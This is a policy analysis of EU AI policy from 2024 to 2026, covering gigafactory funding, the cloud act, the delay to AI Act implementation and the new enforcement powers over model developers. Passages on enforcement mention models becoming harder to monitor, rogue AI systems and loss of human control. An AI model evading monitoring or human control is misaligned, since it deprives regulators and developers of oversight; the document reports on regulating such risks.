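The sites will also start much smaller than their headline size. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, wrote that each would house at least 100,000 chips. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, gives that minimum only for the three larger sites and 75,000 for the other four, and bidders need not reach either number until the second phase. In the first phase, a smaller site need only match Europe's most powerful AI Factory, and a larger one may have up to twice that capacity. Most of the public money for later expansion is in a budget the EU has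 not yet adopted.

### Money, chips and customers

Critics first questioned the programme's funding. Before the tender opened, The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* compared the programme with the Japanese investor SoftBank's plan to invest up to €75 billion in data centres in France alone. It reported that about 70 companies had shown interest but only about ten groups remained. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called planning at national level "completely stupid" and wanted a much larger, Europe-wide effort.

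The Commission responds that public money is meant to attract private capital, not replace it. Virkkunen said in June 2026 that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone". That is a fair defence of the design, but it does not address the timing. Companies are deciding now whether to spend several billion euros, while four fifths of the public contribution depends on a future budget.

A Commission spokesperson, commenting on the delays, told The Next Web only that approval would come "shortly after thorough preparations". Maria Nowicka of interface said she had lost count of the postponements. Delay is expensive because AI chips age quickly. The article *The AI Gigafactory* warned that hardware bought for the sites could be outdated before they open. The two-phase plan reduces this risk somewhat, since consortia can buy some of their equipment later.

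Nearly all of those chips will be American. CEPS criticised the plan's almost exclusive reliance on Nvidia, whose CUDA software ties developers to its hardware, and urged the EU to use several suppliers and open-source tools. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, as a follow-up to the EU–US trade deal. These should make supply more secure, but they don't make Europe less dependent on the United States. To reduce that dependence, the tender requires bidders to present a plan to have European-controlled software running by the fourth year and encourages them to add European-designed hardware over time.

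Open Future criticised the tender for letting "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, serve as anchor customers, and said the services they run at the sites may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. It cited the Commission's own estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of European data-centre demand by 2028. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive said his company would take part only if industry and government guaranteed demand.

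The 77 proposals that the Commission often cites as evidence of interest came from those who want to build gigafactories, not those who would pay to use them. The tender asks bidders for evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, so the bids should give a much better idea of demand than anything published so far.

### Apply AI and the research council

On 8 October 2025 the Commission published the Apply AI Strategy, another of the requests in the mission letter. The strategy covers the public sector and ten industrial sectors, including health care, manufacturing and energy. In it, the Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. The strategy also turns the EU's network of digital advice centres for small firms into "experience centres" for AI. The Commission allocated about €1 billion to it, again from existing programmes.

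The Commission launched the AI Research Council as a pilot in November 2025 under the name RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and funding for scientists who use or develop AI. Zaharieva's research department leads it, which settled the overlap between Virkkunen's instructions and her own largely in Zaharieva's favour. The pilot is a modest start for something Virkkunen had told MEPs would bring the world's best AI researchers together.

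AI use among businesses has grown quickly. The 8% share that Virkkunen cited in 2024 was for 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the share at 13.5% for 2024 and 20% for 2025, counting firms with at least ten employees. The strategy explains little of this growth, because it came out only in October 2025. Cheap chatbots and AI features in ordinary office software are a more likely cause.

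### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, after several postponements, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a "tech sovereignty package". Virkkunen and Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, said the package also included a second Chips Act, an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in the energy system (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*).

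The act aims to support research, expand data-centre capacity and reduce dependence on foreign providers. It seeks to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In Virkkunen's 2024 baseline, Europe's footprint was one third the size of the American one, so tripling it would bring the EU to roughly where the United States stood in 2024. American companies are building fast, so the gap could still be wide by then. Electricity is another limit. Jørgensen expected EU data centres' power demand to more than double between 2024 and 2030, and promised an energy rating scheme for them.

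For cloud services, the act creates four levels of sovereignty, based on criteria such as where the infrastructure is, who controls the software supply chain and how secure the service is. Public bodies would use the levels to judge whether a service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). The Commission proposed this in response to von der Leyen's request for a single cloud policy for public administrations.

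American companies could still operate in the European market under the proposal, but Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) reported that it would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts and warned that even this could anger Washington. The third level includes a clause for recognising providers from outside the EU. *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026), from the defence newsletter Großwald, expected the big cloud companies to lobby hard over the definitions and identified that clause as the one to watch. American providers could keep most public business if lawmakers widen the clause, whereas narrowing it would give European firms a protected market that they may not yet be able to supply. Much of the act's effect will also depend on which uses public bodies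 judge sensitive enough to need a sovereign cloud.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to the act. Contested laws usually take well over a year to pass, and the AI Act took more than three. The funding is also uncertain. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) noted that the package's main figures, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036, were mostly targets for mobilising investment. Virkkunen acknowledged the gap and opened talks with governments and the European Investment Bank on a large European fund to buy stakes in technology companies.

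### The envoy for industrial AI

In the same week, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of Siemens, as its first Special Envoy for Industrial AI. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen and will write a report, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. His brief covers data centres, supercomputing and the supply of chips, all of which were already Virkkunen's responsibility. Spokespeople said he would deal with industrial uses of AI, not legislation, with support from a team inside the Commission, according to Padova News' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*.

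Snabe has no vote in the College and no department, so Virkkunen's formal powers are unchanged. But von der Leyen now has her own source of advice on a subject that is central to Virkkunen's portfolio and close to Séjourné's work on industry.

Forty-one centre-left MEPs raised concerns about a conflict of interest, Euronews reported. In *The 1st EU’s AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026), The Good Lobby and three other campaign organisations called on von der Leyen and Virkkunen to revoke Snabe's appointment. Siemens had joined the private initiative whose €150 billion von der Leyen counted towards InvestAI, and the company could benefit from the policies on which Snabe advises. The Commission replied that he would suspend his work on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European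 Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

On 18 November 2026 Snabe briefed national officials on his approach and on a forthcoming "Blueprint for the Industrial AI Strategy" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). His term is due to end in March, so Virkkunen and Séjourné will probably have to carry out the blueprint.

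## Putting the AI Act into effect, December 2024 to December 2026

Von der Leyen had asked Virkkunen for "timely and predictable implementation" of EU digital law. The AI Act already had a timetable when Virkkunen took office, so anyone could check whether its implementation was on time.

The AI Act's bans took effect first, on 2 February 2025. Virkkunen had promised Parliament guidelines on them, and the Commission published them on 4 February, two days late. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them about five weeks beforehand.

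### The code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of model developers only in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, which left developers 23 days to study it before their duties began.

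The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most powerful models, who must examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that limit and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Extreme risks had been missing from Virkkunen's mission letter and hearing, but the code made them part of her portfolio.

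OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the act, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the code offers less legal protection than following an official technical standard. A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The code gives no such presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then the Commission had still not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

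### Late standards and a dropped liability law

In May 2023, well before Virkkunen arrived, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed. The first finished standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament listed the rest as still in development.

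The standards for the AI Act were already late when Virkkunen took office, and she had acknowledged the urgency before then. The Act lets the Commission write substitute rules, called common specifications, when standards are late, but the Commission moved the deadline for companies instead.

On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a related proposal, the AI liability directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, was meant to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

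The directive belonged to the justice department, so Virkkunen did not make this decision alone. But it left a gap, because the AI Act, which she was in charge of, lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate victims. The EU's revised product liability rules, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, cover defective software that injures people or damages property, but they do not help someone unfairly rejected for a job by an algorithm.

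Axel Voss, a German MEP who had led Parliament's work on the directive, was still complaining in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected liability since the start of its term. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a Politico report of Voss's remarks, adds that other MEPs want to write liability provisions into the AI Act.

### From opposing a delay to proposing one

Virkkunen's position on the timetable changed during 2025. In June she told national ministers that she would not rule out postponing parts of the act if standards were not ready. In early July more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled out both a pause and a grace period. In September she opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, and stressed that the standards had to be ready and national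 authorities in place. That month Mario Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay. It was part of the AI omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act. ("Omnibus" is the Commission's word for a bill that amends several rules at once.)

Virkkunen's support for the timetable had depended on conditions that the standards bodies and many governments failed to meet, so her change of position is less abrupt than it looks. But companies had little way of knowing that in September, and a firm that relied on what she said would have spent the next two months preparing for August 2026.

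Missing standards were the official reason for the delay and a real one, but fears about competitiveness also slowed the act's implementation, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk.

### What the omnibus changed

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation and turned the final deadlines into fixed dates. The Council gave its approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

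| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Regulatory sandboxes in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

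Although the omnibus loosened some rules, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. Lawmakers also gave companies less time to start marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

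The simplification law also gave Virkkunen's department a larger supervisory role. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, such as a chatbot, the department's AI Office can supervise the product as well as the model. National authorities remain the supervisors in some areas, including policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

The Commission can now limit how the AI Act applies to products that have their own safety laws, where the two sets of requirements are similar. The act no longer covers machinery directly, and the Commission can add AI requirements through the machinery law instead.

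### The case for the delay and the case against

The practical case for waiting is strong. A company that makes recruitment software has to show that its product is accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the act does not set an acceptable error rate or define adequate oversight. Without standards that turn these requirements into tests, each company must interpret them itself, and may have to redo the work when the standard arrives. That is easier for large firms than for the small ones von der Leyen had asked Virkkunen to protect.

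Job applicants and borrowers judged by these systems will wait another 16 months for safeguards that lawmakers agreed in 2024. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but the AI Act would have made developers check their products before selling them. In its *Open Letter*, the digital rights group epicenter.works urged Virkkunen and the EU's national leaders to keep implementation on track to protect people's rights. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

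The omnibus also disappointed some critics of the act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus left most of those demands in place. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they only gave the EU more time.

The delay also made EU law less predictable. Companies that had prepared early gained nothing from it, and others learned that a deadline may move if enough of them are unready. The new fixed dates give firms something to plan around, but they apply whether or not the standards are finished. When the first standard appeared in October 2026, 14 months remained before the first of the new deadlines. If most of the other standards are still missing in late 2027, Virkkunen will again have to choose between delaying the rules and applying them without those standards.

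The Commission has shown some signs of preparing earlier this time. In November 2026 it published a draft template that some users of high-risk systems can use for their required assessments of the effects on people's rights. That requirement starts in December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January, as Uuk reported.

### The powers of August 2026

The omnibus did not change the timetable for supervising general-purpose models. The new duties had applied to developers since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers in the EU, called the office's approach in that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

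On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four main powers:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself, and demand access to the model in order to do so.
- It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. The act's 7% ceiling on fines applies to banned practices, not breaches of the model rules, though some reports, including a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, give 7% as the top fine.

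The AI Office first used the mildest of these powers, sending model developers what it called a "simple request for information" on 24 August. Mätzler found that the request was not as simple as this title suggested, and reported that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models.

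More than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, received the requests, but the Commission has not named the companies. A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026).

Few people were available to read the companies' answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. These are probably the same unit at slightly different times. Either figure amounts to little more than one person for each company the unit questioned. The AI Office as a whole is larger, but most of its staff work on other things. The unit can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts.

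During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both involved in safety incidents that made international headlines. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first real test of the new powers. In November, according to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

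By early December the Commission had announced no fines or market restrictions under the model rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court. But the companies release new models every few months, so an investigation at the usual pace could end after they have replaced the model being investigated.

### Can the act deal with rogue systems?

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act covers a model's entire lifecycle and can address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She rejected technology companies' complaints that the act was already out of date. She said lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

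The main legal doubt concerns testing before release. The New York Times pointed out that the act generally exempts such testing, which leaves the legal status of some incidents unclear. Accounts of the August powers also differ on this, since Stan wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

Both readings have a basis in the law. The act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. But developers of the most powerful models must have assessed the risks by the time they release them, and under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run. Virkkunen's argument is therefore strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, and much weaker for one that a company keeps for internal use. The courts have not yet ruled on either case.

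Other critics accept the law but fault its enforcement. Voss's criticism is the most awkward for the Commission because he belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen. According to Uuk, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology.

In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, together with two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check figures such as computing use and test results. The second criticism is more serious, because the Commission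 can decide to be stricter at any time but cannot check a developer's test results without people who know how to repeat the tests.

Virkkunen's own department also faces the difficulty of applying two laws to one product. On 31 August the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so ChatGPT now falls under both that law and the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Both teams work for DG CONNECT, so Virkkunen can arrange this without asking another commissioner.

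### "Pace the frontier"

In her State of the Union speech to Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing dangers from models that improve themselves. She told MEPs that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

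Four days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for an industry slowdown, outside evaluators, and a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noted that much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025.

Von der Leyen's plan was modest compared with her warning. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its official summary of the speech, includes a promise to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", which would still leave the companies to set the pace. She described the AI Act as "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" but proposed no new limits on development. She also said Europe did not need to develop the most advanced models itself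 to gain the most from them.

Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported varied reactions in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, thought von der Leyen was unusually direct about the risks. He still wanted clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and an explanation of what Europe would do if a developer could not show that its system remained under human control.

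### The search for international rules

Virkkunen has acknowledged that the most capable models come from the United States and China, so the EU can influence them only through its market or agreements. Von der Leyen wants to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation and early warning, while Virkkunen has taken on the harder task of persuading the US government.

At a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina in early September, the American hosts urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Virkkunen told Axios there that the two sides' differences were "not so big" in practice. Europe regulates in advance, she said, but the United States often reaches similar protections through the courts and state laws. The comparison holds better for consumer harm than for extreme risks, where a lawsuit after the event may come too late.

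She later promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, Uuk reported. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported a new EU push for a global pact. Virkkunen said she was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time.

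### The Commission's own account

The mission letters also required every commissioner to report each year on simplification, implementation and enforcement. Virkkunen's first report is among the European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Reports on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), which cover January to July 2025. Her second covers the following twelve months.

The Commission published *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, a summary of the second report, on 4 November 2026. The summary presents the omnibus as part of "a clear path for developing responsible AI in Europe" and mentions a new help desk for companies and authorities with questions about the AI Act. It cites enforcement cases under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and cybersecurity law, but none under the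 AI Act. The reporting period ended on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on AI models.

In the report Virkkunen also promises a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. Von der Leyen told Parliament in September that the Commission's twelve omnibus proposals across all policy areas were cutting administrative costs by around €17 billion a year (von der Leyen (2026), in *State of the Union 2026 Address*). No comparable figure exists for the value of the AI Act's safeguards to the people they protect, so the savings from a delay are easier to present than the protection lost. Virkkunen's next report, due in late 2027, will be the first to cover a year in which she could fine an AI developer.
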